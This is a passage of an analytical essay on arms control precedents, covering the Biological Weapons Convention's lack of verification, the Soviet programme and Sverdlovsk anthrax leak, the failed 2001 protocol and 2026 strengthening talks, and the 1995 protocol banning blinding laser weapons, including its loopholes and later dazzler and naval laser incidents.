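The treaty gave its parties nine months from its entry into force in March 1975 to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use, but nobody checked whether they had done so. The United States reported that it had finished, and the Soviet Union declared that it had nothing to destroy.

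Each party must also forbid the same activities on its own territory. Britain passed a Biological Weapons Act in 1974, but the United States had no equivalent criminal law until 1990, and some countries still have little or no such legislation. The treaty applies to private groups only through these laws. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to make effective biological weapons.

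A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The parties met, heard both sides and could not decide who was right.

A party may also complain to the UN Security Council, which can order an investigation. But any of the Council's five permanent members, including three that have had biological weapons programmes, can veto an investigation. The first complaint came in 2022, half a century after the treaty opened for signature, when Russia accused the United States of running weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against one, and the other ten members abstained. Fluegel describes the Russian claims as disinformation.

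Since the late 1980s the parties have also sent each other yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but for much of that time fewer than half took part. Under a separate arrangement, the UN Secretary-General can now investigate an alleged biological attack, but not secret production. This restores part of what Britain had wanted. Fluegel describes the whole system as a "gentleman's agreement", despite its diplomatic form.

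### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC on the day it opened for signature and, with Britain and the United States, became one of the three governments that keep its official records. At about the same time, it began greatly expanding its biological weapons work. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making medicines, to work alongside the army's laboratories.

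At its height in the 1980s the Soviet programme had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff. Some estimates put the staff at as many as 60,000, many times the size of the American programme that Nixon had closed. It worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. The Soviet Union was preparing smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate it, having proposed the worldwide eradication campaign and supplied much of the vaccine.

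Former participants have said that Soviet leaders assumed the Americans were cheating too. The retired American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that US intelligence strengthened this assumption by using double agents to pass false hints of a secret American programme. If so, inspections of American sites might have helped by giving the Soviet government evidence that Nixon's renunciation was real. The Soviet government might also have continued its programme anyway, since secret weapons are more useful when the other side has none.

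On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a laboratory accident and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to inspect the site. Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian authorities let Meselson bring a team to the city. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist on the team, interviewed the victims' families to find out where each victim had been in the first days of April.

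The team published its results in *Science* in 1994. When it mapped where the victims had been during the day, most fell in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cows had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Bad meat could not easily explain this pattern, because it would have made people ill wherever they had bought or eaten it.

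The investigation was excellent, but the treaty contributed nothing to it. The team could investigate only because the government responsible for the accident had fallen and two doctors had risked their careers. By then, defectors had already exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and British and American leaders began privately pressing Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme.

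In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had continued after the treaty and that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been Communist Party chief at the time. That April he decreed an end to offensive work. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, and the Russian army's laboratories never opened to outsiders. The US State Department has said in recent reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

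South Africa's apartheid government also ran a biological weapons programme in the 1980s, much smaller than the Soviet Union's, although it had joined the treaty. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, made biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded many governments that the BWC needed verification. In 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol to provide it. By 2001 the draft ran to about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and asked questions where a declaration seemed unclear. A party could also have demanded an investigation of a site it suspected.

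On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft and that no change of wording could rescue it. Mahley gave three main reasons:

1. The protocol would not catch cheats. A government with something to hide could leave a site off its declaration or clean it before a visit, and a visit that found nothing might give false confidence.
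2. Visits would expose secrets. Inspectors could learn about weak points in American defences against biological attack, or about commercial processes that biotechnology companies had spent heavily to develop.
3. It would weaken export controls, because some countries wanted the protocol to limit the right of others to refuse them equipment.

Supporters of the protocol, who included many of America's European allies, answered that it could be useful without catching every cheat. They argued that a country that had to maintain a false declaration and prepare false answers for visitors would spend more on its weapons programme and run a greater risk of exposure. They also pointed out that chemical companies already admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a company cover up equipment and restrict access to sensitive areas. Some added that American negotiators, under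 pressure from the drug industry, had helped to weaken the visits before their government criticised them as inadequate.

Both supporters and opponents of the protocol could cite Iraq. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors there had powers that no ordinary treaty would grant, and Iraq still denied having made biological weapons until 1995. Opponents could reasonably ask what a few visits with weaker powers would achieve. But the inspectors did discredit Iraq's denial. They found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and it had no convincing explanation. Their access had allowed them to apply the general purpose criterion.

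On balance, the American criticism of the draft was sound but did not justify rejecting it. The protocol would probably have missed a small, well-hidden programme, but regular visits would have made a programme on the Soviet scale, with dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff, much harder to hide. After rejecting the draft, the United States offered only national measures and voluntary steps, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

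The worry about secrets concerned biodefence as well as trade. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study how it worked. The government called this defensive, but some lawyers thought it broke Article I, which forbids building such a device whatever the motive. The protocol would have given other governments more opportunity to ask about such projects.

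A few weeks later, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. The protocol would have offered little protection against one person with legitimate access.

### The strengthening talks in 2026

The parties set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. It works by consensus and covers seven topics, including verification, scientific advances and help for poorer countries.

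The group was meant to finish in December 2025 but ran out of time. Russia blocked the agenda at the parties' annual meeting that followed, and the meeting closed after a day. By August 2026 the group had held more than 50 days of talks. It was working through a draft report in which delegations used green for agreed passages and yellow for those agreed only informally. On the second day of the August session, the chair said that 90.6 per cent of the text was green.

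The talks were further from success than that figure suggests, because agreement on each passage was provisional until delegations accepted the whole report, and the remaining tenth contained most of the hard questions. The day before, several delegations had refused to confirm passages they had accepted in private. The chair told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody."

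CBW Events, which publishes daily reports by the specialist Richard Guthrie on the talks, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also queried the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification and opposed letting bodies outside the treaty, such as the European Union, pay for assistance.

An older dispute concerns trade. The BWC requires its parties to share biological technology for peaceful purposes but forbids them to help anyone make weapons. Importing countries complain that exporters use the second duty as an excuse to ignore the first. Exporters insist on deciding for themselves what to sell. The August session made progress on a body to review new science but left this dispute open, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI),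 an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The session ended with only a short procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that a conference of all the parties could adopt it in 2027, according to *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (Hürriyet Daily News). *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported him as saying that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance.

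Even full agreement on the draft discussed in December 2025 would not have created inspections. The draft proposed another working group to develop ways to check compliance, "including possible legally binding measures". The chair warned in August that if the 2027 conference merely began a new process, its results might have to wait until the next conference in 2032, 31 years after the protocol failed. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Espona, Roul and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Pugwash movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, argues that the ban needs a permanent institution, a verification system and a scientific review body to stay relevant.

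### Trump's AI verification proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the proposal "brilliant". The system would use AI to check compliance with the BWC, which is a different task from checking compliance with a treaty on AI.

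Nobody published a plan, but in December 2025 American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva to explain the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes the event. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in the final paragraph of his speech and did not connect it with AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would make sure that such a system worked and keep people's trust in it, the officials avoided the question.

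Fluegel took a more hopeful view shortly before that event. He agreed that AI would not solve the verification problem by itself, but thought the speech mattered politically because American governments had resisted verification for more than twenty years. He argued that diplomats should use the opportunity to draw the administration into practical work, even if that work was mostly about better reporting, and warned that the opportunity would otherwise pass. The American questions about "legally-binding" measures in August 2026 suggest that the government's position on verification had changed less than the speech implied.

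AI can search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images far faster than people can, and might flag a laboratory whose purchases do not fit its stated work. But somebody would then have to inspect the laboratory, and the BWC gives nobody the right to do that. Software could have flagged the 1979 deaths in Sverdlovsk as suspicious, but the American government already believed they were.

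### Whether the ban worked

CBW Events argues that the treaty has succeeded. Since the 1970s commentators have predicted that biological weapons would spread widely, but they have not, and Guthrie gives the treaty a major share of the credit. No government today says that it has biological weapons or claims a right to them, whereas several parade their nuclear missiles. The governments that broke the treaty hid their programmes, which made them more expensive and harder to use as a threat.

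Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also count the biological ban among the most successful arms agreements, though they note that it has been violated. They judge an agreement by whether it restrains what states do, and argue that few do so perfectly. But they add that weapons states can develop in secret may need a formal verification system, which the BWC has never had.

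It is hard to credit the treaty with much of the restraint, because much of it came first. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, and Nixon ended the American one more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. Many other members had no programme and no plans for one. The treaty may have kept some of them from starting one, especially as biology became cheaper and more capable, but nobody can say how many.

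The Soviet Union is a better test of the treaty, because it had the means and the desire to build the weapons and a rival to build them against. The treaty failed completely for about twenty years, neither preventing the Soviet programme nor giving other countries a way to prove that it existed. At most, the treaty helped at the end, when Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow keep a promise it had already made, and Yeltsin could present closing the programme as a legal duty.

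Both readings of the record are therefore correct. The norm against biological weapons held among governments that had little wish for them or could get by without them, but not for a powerful government that wanted them badly and expected to get away with it. The BWC is a much more encouraging precedent for campaigners hoping to stop a technology from spreading to dozens of countries than for those trying to restrain a determined rival.

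The United States could also withstand the Soviet breach for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. It had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it did not need biological weapons to deter a Soviet attack. This was why Nixon could give them up without waiting for other countries, and why an agreement without inspections seemed an acceptable risk in 1972. A government that expected a cheating rival to gain a decisive advantage would have had much more reason to insist on inspections or refuse to sign.

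## The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons

The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty from 1980. Governments avoided the BWC's verification problem by banning only the use and transfer of the weapons, not their production. Negotiators in Vienna settled the protocol in less than three weeks.

Both draft treaties on superintelligence cite this protocol, which is usually described as a ban on a weapon that nobody had yet used. That is close to the truth, but the United States had worked on the weapon for twenty years and had just ordered the first batch.

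### How far along the weapon was

The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy part of the retina in a fraction of a second. The beam is silent and arrives at the speed of light. Goggles can block a single wavelength, but engineers can build a laser that emits several.

Armies had used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later to mark targets for guided bombs. These devices sometimes injured eyes by accident. In 1975 and 1976, American companies began work on lasers meant as weapons, but the early results were poor. The US Army cancelled a laser for tanks and helicopters in 1983 because it weighed too much, and cancelled another for helicopters in 1986. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on some warships in the early 1980s and later gave it up.

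In May 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons*, which gave the first full list of American programmes, ten in all. The Pentagon described them all as weapons against optical equipment, such as gunsights and night-vision devices, but all of them could apparently blind people too.

| Programme | Position in May 1995 |
|---|---|
| Laser Countermeasure System | Fits on a rifle; the army hoped to start production in June |
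| Saber 203 | Fits in a grenade shell; Marines took it to Somalia, but senior officials stopped its experimental use there |
| Dazer | Portable prototype in the hands of special operations forces |
| Stingray | Vehicle-mounted; two prototypes went to the 1991 Gulf War but saw no use |
| Outrider | Vehicle-mounted prototype awaiting money for production |
| Perseus | Similar to Saber 203; no current funding |
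| Cobra, Coronet Prince | Supposedly dead, but the developers were still promoting them |
| Compass Hammer, Cameo Bluejay | Unknown |

The Pentagon itself does not seem to have had a complete list. Two months earlier, an assistant secretary of defence had told members of Congress that the department had only two such systems.

The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which clipped onto an M16 rifle and drew power from a backpack. The army said it could burn out a human retina at 3,000 feet, or about 900 metres. On 31 August 1995 the army gave the manufacturer, Lockheed Sanders, a $16.8 million contract for 50 prototypes and 25 low-power training versions. The army wanted about 2,500 in all, at $85,000 to $100,000 each, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a second report published that September. Operational units were to test the prototypes, and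 a decision on full production was due in early 1997.

A Chinese weapon was already on the market by spring 1995, when the state arms company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted "Portable Laser Disturber", at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet was more explicit than American documents, and listed among its major applications the ability to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Human Rights Watch also named Russia, Ukraine, France, Britain, Israel and Germany as countries with reported research programmes.

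On the five-stage scale from idea to use, the weapon was therefore a prototype about to enter production. Whether anyone had used it is less certain than the protocol's admirers suggest. An American military intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, but it based that judgement on reports of injuries and on purchases of lasers, and nobody has confirmed it.

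### Nine years of indifference

Government experts discussed laser weapons at two conferences in the 1970s, where some participants thought them unlikely to appear soon. Sweden and Switzerland made the first formal attempt at a ban in 1986, when they submitted a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the national Red Cross societies. The resolution would have declared it illegal to use lasers against people because they cause unnecessary suffering. States had first written down at St Petersburg in 1868 the principle that weapons should not cause such suffering.

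A few states with an interest in the weapons objected. Most of the others knew about American plans to shoot down missiles with lasers in space, but had never heard of small lasers for use against infantry and took them for science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, took part in much of what followed. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987, without success.

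The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between June 1989 and April 1991. The first considered whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity and whether the weapons would blind people. The second examined the engineering and the medicine. At the third, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the law. They disagreed about whether existing rules made the weapons illegal, but the great majority wanted a specific treaty rule and thought a new protocol to the CCW was the sensible place for it.

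The ICRC held the third meeting because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. The US Army's lawyers had made a similar argument in a 1988 memorandum, calling laser injuries "more humane" than those from comparable weapons and finding nothing unlawful in blinding an enemy. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, answered that blindness should be compared with the usual effects of conventional weapons, not with death. Rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and roughly half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days, while a soldier with burned retinas never does. Her point is a good one, though she was not a neutral observer, since she attended the negotiations as a consultant to Human Rights Watch.

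Human Rights Watch also replied that nobody planned to use the lasers as a merciful substitute for bullets, and that soldiers would blind or dazzle an enemy and then shoot him. The two replies are hard to combine, since an enemy killed soon after losing his sight would not have to live with blindness. But both undermine the claim that the weapon would make war kinder.

### A place on somebody else's agenda

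The CCW suited the campaign because it was designed to let states add protocols as new weapons emerged. It started in 1980 with three protocols, on landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays.

The CCW had no regular timetable for reviewing its rules, but a single party could demand a review conference if none had been held within ten years of its entry into force. France asked for one in February 1993 because of the growing public outcry over landmines. Sweden pressed hard for wording that would let the conference consider other weapons too, and got an oblique sentence that did not mention lasers. Most governments were reluctant to spend time on lasers.

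At a preparatory meeting in August 1994, Sweden proposed a ban on using laser beams to seriously damage people's eyesight. The ICRC wanted a wider rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would apply whatever the means. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke favoured some ban on blinding with lasers, but several later said they could not accept a rule about blinding in general. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. The conference was likely to require consensus, in which case the US objection would have been enough to block the protocol.

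### "Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?"

Alfred Thayer Mahan had objected in 1899 that nobody could show gas shells to be cruel before they existed. Campaigners against blinding lasers faced the same difficulty, since they had no victims to show. In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The brochure described the known weapons, how they damage the eye, why protection was not possible, and what sudden blindness does to people. The ICRC appealed to governments to act before large numbers of soldiers or civilians were blinded.

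Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, singled out the photographs as particularly effective. They showed an injury that readers could recognise without understanding how lasers work, and they linked the laser to a weapon that most governments had already outlawed.

The comparison was only partly accurate. The brochure made lasers look worse than they were in one respect, because gas burned and choked as well as blinded, and it drifted over everyone in its path, whereas a laser harms only the people in its beam. But the comparison understated the harm to the individual victim, because most of the men whom mustard gas blinded in 1918 got their sight back within weeks, while a burned retina does not heal. Campaigners could defend the comparison because the expert meetings had already established what a laser does to an eye. Without that work, opponents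 could have dismissed the photographs as scaremongering.

The brochure did not prove that anyone was about to make the weapons in quantity. The ICRC told the 1995 conference that they would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, but the American model cost $85,000 or more. Norinco's appearance at the arms fair was much better evidence that large-scale production was near. Doswald-Beck writes that the Chinese and American products at first seemed discouraging, but helped the campaign because ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if ever, stopped being indifferent.

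That sequence weakens the protocol as proof that governments can act on foresight. Although the ban came before the weapons were used, Sweden had warned governments for nine years, and most took little notice until two manufacturers had a product.

### Washington changes its mind

In the winter of 1994–95, Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums wrote to President Clinton and the secretaries of state and defence, urging them to support a protocol. Clinton replied in February that talks on lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the three legislators were among the leaders of the campaign against landmines.

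The Human Rights Watch report in May, the press coverage and further approaches from the ICRC led the Pentagon to review its laser programmes and its opposition to a treaty. Fifty-one senators and representatives signed a letter to the defence secretary, William Perry, on 31 July. The army signed its contract with Lockheed Sanders on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited "the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to forbid them.

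The contract and the policy were compatible on paper, though they looked contradictory. The Pentagon maintained that the Laser Countermeasure System attacked optical equipment and that any harm to eyes was a side effect. Army lawyers had written in 1994 that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the system. The words "unenhanced vision" leave out anyone looking through binoculars or a gunsight, and Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's office had chosen them to save every existing programme.

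Perry had found little support among senior officers for blinding as a tactic. His deputy under secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, told *The Washington Post* that many people were uncomfortable with it and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements". The army wanted 2,500 of the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Lodal's remark unless the army and Perry's office disagreed.

### Article 1: which lasers?

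The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. The German ambassador who chaired the committee on lasers set aside four half-days for its work, to leave the rest of the time for landmines. China had not said whether it would support a protocol, but told the committee at its first session that it was ready to negotiate.

Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. It protects only "unenhanced vision". The phrase "specifically designed" came from Perry's statement, and delegations disagreed about what it meant. The Americans said it would cover a laser that had blinding as one of several functions, while the French took it to mean a laser whose only function was blinding. Britain preferred "primarily", the word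 in the earlier draft.

Under the French reading, any manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving its weapon a second use. The ICRC argued that a prohibition should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text. They did so at the final session by making the article expressly cover weapons with more than one function, which closed the largest gap in the American wording.

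The Americans also defined "unenhanced vision", as sight with the naked eye or with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. They said openly that the purpose was to exclude systems for countering optical equipment from the ban.

### Why production stayed legal

The draft brought to Vienna had the word "produce" in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. Ten states wanted to keep the word, but four argued that a production ban would require verification and that the conference had no time to negotiate it. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive.

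A ban on producing blinding lasers would have been hard to verify. A rangefinder and a blinding weapon can use similar components and even the same wavelength, so a factory inspector would have to judge what the maker intended. This difficulty did not rule out a ban, since the BWC had banned production without inspectors 23 years earlier, and its parties had accepted the risk of cheating. But by 1995 they knew how badly the Soviet Union had cheated, which may have made another unverified production ban harder to defend.

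A ban on transfer was easier to check from outside because exporters advertise their weapons, as Norinco had. Austria argued that without such a ban, a party to the protocol might sell the weapon to a state outside it, which could then use it. Several delegations resisted at first, saying they were already having enough trouble with the wording on use, but they asked their capitals for new instructions and accepted the ban by 5 October. Peters describes the result as the first agreement to outlaw both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

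Perry wrote to Evans in May 1996 that although the protocol did not prohibit research, development or production, his department had no intention of spending money on weapons it could not use. This was a department policy, so a successor could change it.

### Article 2: soldiers who blind by accident

The most difficult article concerned lasers not designed to blind. The earlier draft would have banned soldiers from using any laser beam against eyesight "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge, and wanted the duty to fall on the state instead. Britain said the draft would force it to restrict its ordinary lasers, which would make its other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that the conference should worry more about the victims of blinding than about potential war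 criminals.

Germany then proposed to forbid only orders to blind. China found this too weak, because it would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. On 3 October a small group produced a text about using lasers "in accordance with their normal function". Sweden thought that too vague and kept a few delegations talking into the evening. The resulting text obliges states to "take all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding unenhanced vision, including by training their forces.

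This rule is weaker than the one most delegations wanted. Many governments would have accepted a plain ban on blinding as a method of warfare, and several, including Mexico and Ecuador, declared at the end that they read the protocol as one. The American delegation objected even to those statements.

### Article 3 and the man with the binoculars

Under Article 3, the protocol does not cover blinding as "an incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate use of lasers. During the same evening's talks, someone added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Doswald-Beck thinks that some delegations needed the addition to accept Article 2.

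Suppose a soldier is watching the enemy through ordinary binoculars that magnify seven times. An enemy soldier sees the glint of the lenses and aims a laser at them. The binoculars are undamaged, but they concentrate the beam about fifty times, and it burns the watcher's retinas. The soldier who fired could say that he had aimed at optical equipment.

If the watcher instead sits inside a vehicle and looks at a screen connected to a camera, the same beam overloads the camera's sensor. The screen goes blank, but nobody's eyes are in the path of the light.

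Article 3 plainly permits a laser attack on a camera. Doswald-Beck argues that it does not permit one on binoculars, because the beam can only blind the person using them, and that blindness is "deliberate and direct" and cannot be incidental. Peters reads the article the same way.

They are right about the meaning of "incidental", but the gap remains because Article 3 only makes an exception. An attack outside that exception is illegal under the protocol only if Article 1 or Article 2 forbids it, and both concern unenhanced vision, which a person looking through binoculars does not have. A government could therefore claim that the protocol does not ban a laser designed only to blind people who are looking through optics.

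A laser that can blind people through optics at several kilometres can also blind the naked eye at several hundred metres. This makes it harder in practice for its owner to maintain that the known effect on the naked eye was not part of the design. Still, whether Article 1 bans a laser depends on what its designers intended, not on what it can do. The European Parliament welcomed the protocol in November 1995 but regretted its "loopholes", which it said included weapons that target optical systems.

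### Article 4: how blind is blind?

Austria and the United States both wanted to define blindness by a number on the Snellen scale, which opticians use. Austria proposed 20/200, which means that a person sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. The United States proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury before the law applied.

The ICRC brought an eye specialist, Professor Marshall, to Vienna to explain that defining blindness by a figure on the visual acuity scale did not make much sense. The scale measures blur, and doctors use it for conditions such as cataracts. A laser destroys patches of the retina and can leave a hole in the middle of a person's sight. Marshall recommended describing what the victim could no longer do. A few delegations insisted on keeping a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed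 it.

The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, and it sets the threshold for serious disability at visual acuity below 20/200 "measured using both eyes". A soldier blinded in one eye by a laser, as a sniper looking through a telescopic sight might be, would not count as permanently blind if the other eye were sound.

Delegations ran out of time to settle two other matters. They agreed that the protocol should also apply in civil wars, but they planned to copy the wording from the revised landmine rules, and when the landmine talks broke down they adopted the protocol without such a provision. The CCW's parties closed this gap only in 2001, with an amendment that extends the convention and its protocols to civil wars for the states that accept it. Austria, supported by India, had also proposed a mild duty to consult about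 compliance problems, but delegations didn't find time to discuss it, so the protocol itself has no procedure for dealing with a suspected breach.

### What happened to the weapons

The deputy defence secretary cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System on 5 October 1995, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol's text. The Pentagon announced the decision on 12 October, and the conference adopted the protocol the next day. The Pentagon's spokesman said that Defence Secretary William Perry wanted the United States to take the lead in "swearing off" lasers intended to blind. He also said that the weapon had little real value and that its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else, as The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reported. The army had already spent $23 million on the weapon.

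Norinco appears to have taken its laser off the market soon afterwards. China's delegate praised the protocol for outlawing an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it.

A US Army legal memorandum of November 1995 argued that the parties to the protocol had meant to forbid only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual enemies. Leahy and Evans told Perry that this interpretation would make the protocol meaningless, and Perry rejected it in May 1996.

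The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. About 110 states have joined it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, although the United States did not join until 2009. The 1995 conference suggested that later meetings might consider production, stockpiling and compliance. The parties have still not banned production or stockpiling, but in 2006 they agreed on a compliance mechanism for the CCW and its protocols, which provides for consultation, reporting and a pool of experts. The CCW itself is in poor condition. Its parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted one day instead of the planned three and dealt only with administrative and procedural business (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*).

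### Dazzlers

A dazzler is a laser that temporarily overwhelms a person's sight without, in principle, doing permanent damage. The protocol allows dazzlers because Article 1 covers only permanent blindness. Soldiers and guards use them to warn off drivers and boats, or to spoil an attacker's aim.

On the day before the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch warned of an "explosion" of American dazzler programmes that might be blinding weapons in disguise. It named nine and said that some, including Saber 203 and a descendant of the Laser Countermeasure System, appeared to be modified versions of old blinding systems.

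A laser designed to dazzle may also blind, because a beam weakens with distance and one bright enough to dazzle somebody far away may burn the retina of somebody close. In the 1990s, several specialists told the campaigners that a laser that could only dazzle was impossible. Engineers have since partly solved the problem by adding a rangefinder that reduces the power when a person is near. This makes an accident less likely, but a determined soldier could still misuse the device, and an outsider cannot easily tell a careful design from a dangerous one.

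Under the protocol, states gave up lasers that blind people permanently but kept dazzlers, which blind them only briefly. Dazzlers do most of what an army could want from a permanently blinding laser.

### Lasers at sea

Most of the reported incidents since then have happened at sea in peacetime, and such incidents began before the protocol. During the 1980s American officials repeatedly accused Soviet ships of pointing lasers at aircraft. In June 1989 the two governments signed an agreement to prevent dangerous military activities, including harmful uses of lasers, but four more incidents followed that October and November, one of which harmed an American crew member's sight.

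In 2020 the US Navy accused a Chinese destroyer of aiming a laser at one of its patrol aircraft near Guam. Australia made a similar complaint in 2022, and Germany did so in 2025 over an aircraft on a European mission in the Red Sea. China denied the accusations. In November 2025 the British defence secretary, John Healey, said that the Russian spy ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at air force pilots tracking it north of Scotland. He warned Moscow over the ship's conduct (Defense News, *UK defense secretary warns Russia over spy ship course*, 2025).

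Ships have also been targets. The Philippine Coast Guard said that a laser from a Chinese vessel had temporarily blinded Philippine crew members on 6 February 2023, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). A Facebook post in late 2026 falsely claimed that a Chinese navy laser had blinded a Filipino soldier aboard the BRP *Sierra Madre*, a grounded ship that serves as an outpost in the South China Sea, according to a 1 December fact check by VERA Files, *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026).

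These incidents are dangerous, above all for pilots flying low over water, but they are weak evidence that anyone has broken the protocol. The protocol regulates armed conflict, and the governments involved were at peace with each other. The lasers may have been rangefinders or dazzlers, which it permits. None of the governments that complained reported that a crew member had gone permanently blind. The incidents suggest that navies find it useful to point a bright light at an opponent's eyes, and that they stop short of blinding.

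### The ban or the weapon?

Sceptics of early bans can make a strong case that blinding lasers failed on their own. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield lasers, by some estimates, without fully fielding one. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens it. The soldier firing it may not be able to tell whether he has hit anything, and he may have to be exactly in line with a sniper's telescope to hit the sniper's eye. Guided weapons could already destroy a tank from farther away. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who had worked on the programmes and concluded that the lasers had very limited military utility. This finding supported the ban it was seeking, but Lodal and the Pentagon's spokesman said much the same.

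The same governments also negotiated restrictions on landmines, in the same city and weeks and under the same consensus rule. Many armies owned and relied on landmines, and the governments failed to agree, even though landmines had far more victims than blinding lasers and there was far more public pressure to restrict them.

But the army signed the contract for the weapon only five weeks before the programme ended, and the Marine Corps had recently issued a formal statement that it needed a similar laser. American officials had also taken the threat seriously when they thought that the Soviet Union might build such a weapon, and an unnamed official had called the effect on morale "horrendous". The Pentagon mentioned the heavy backpack only when it had to explain a cancellation that human rights groups had demanded, so it had a motive to play down the weapon's usefulness.

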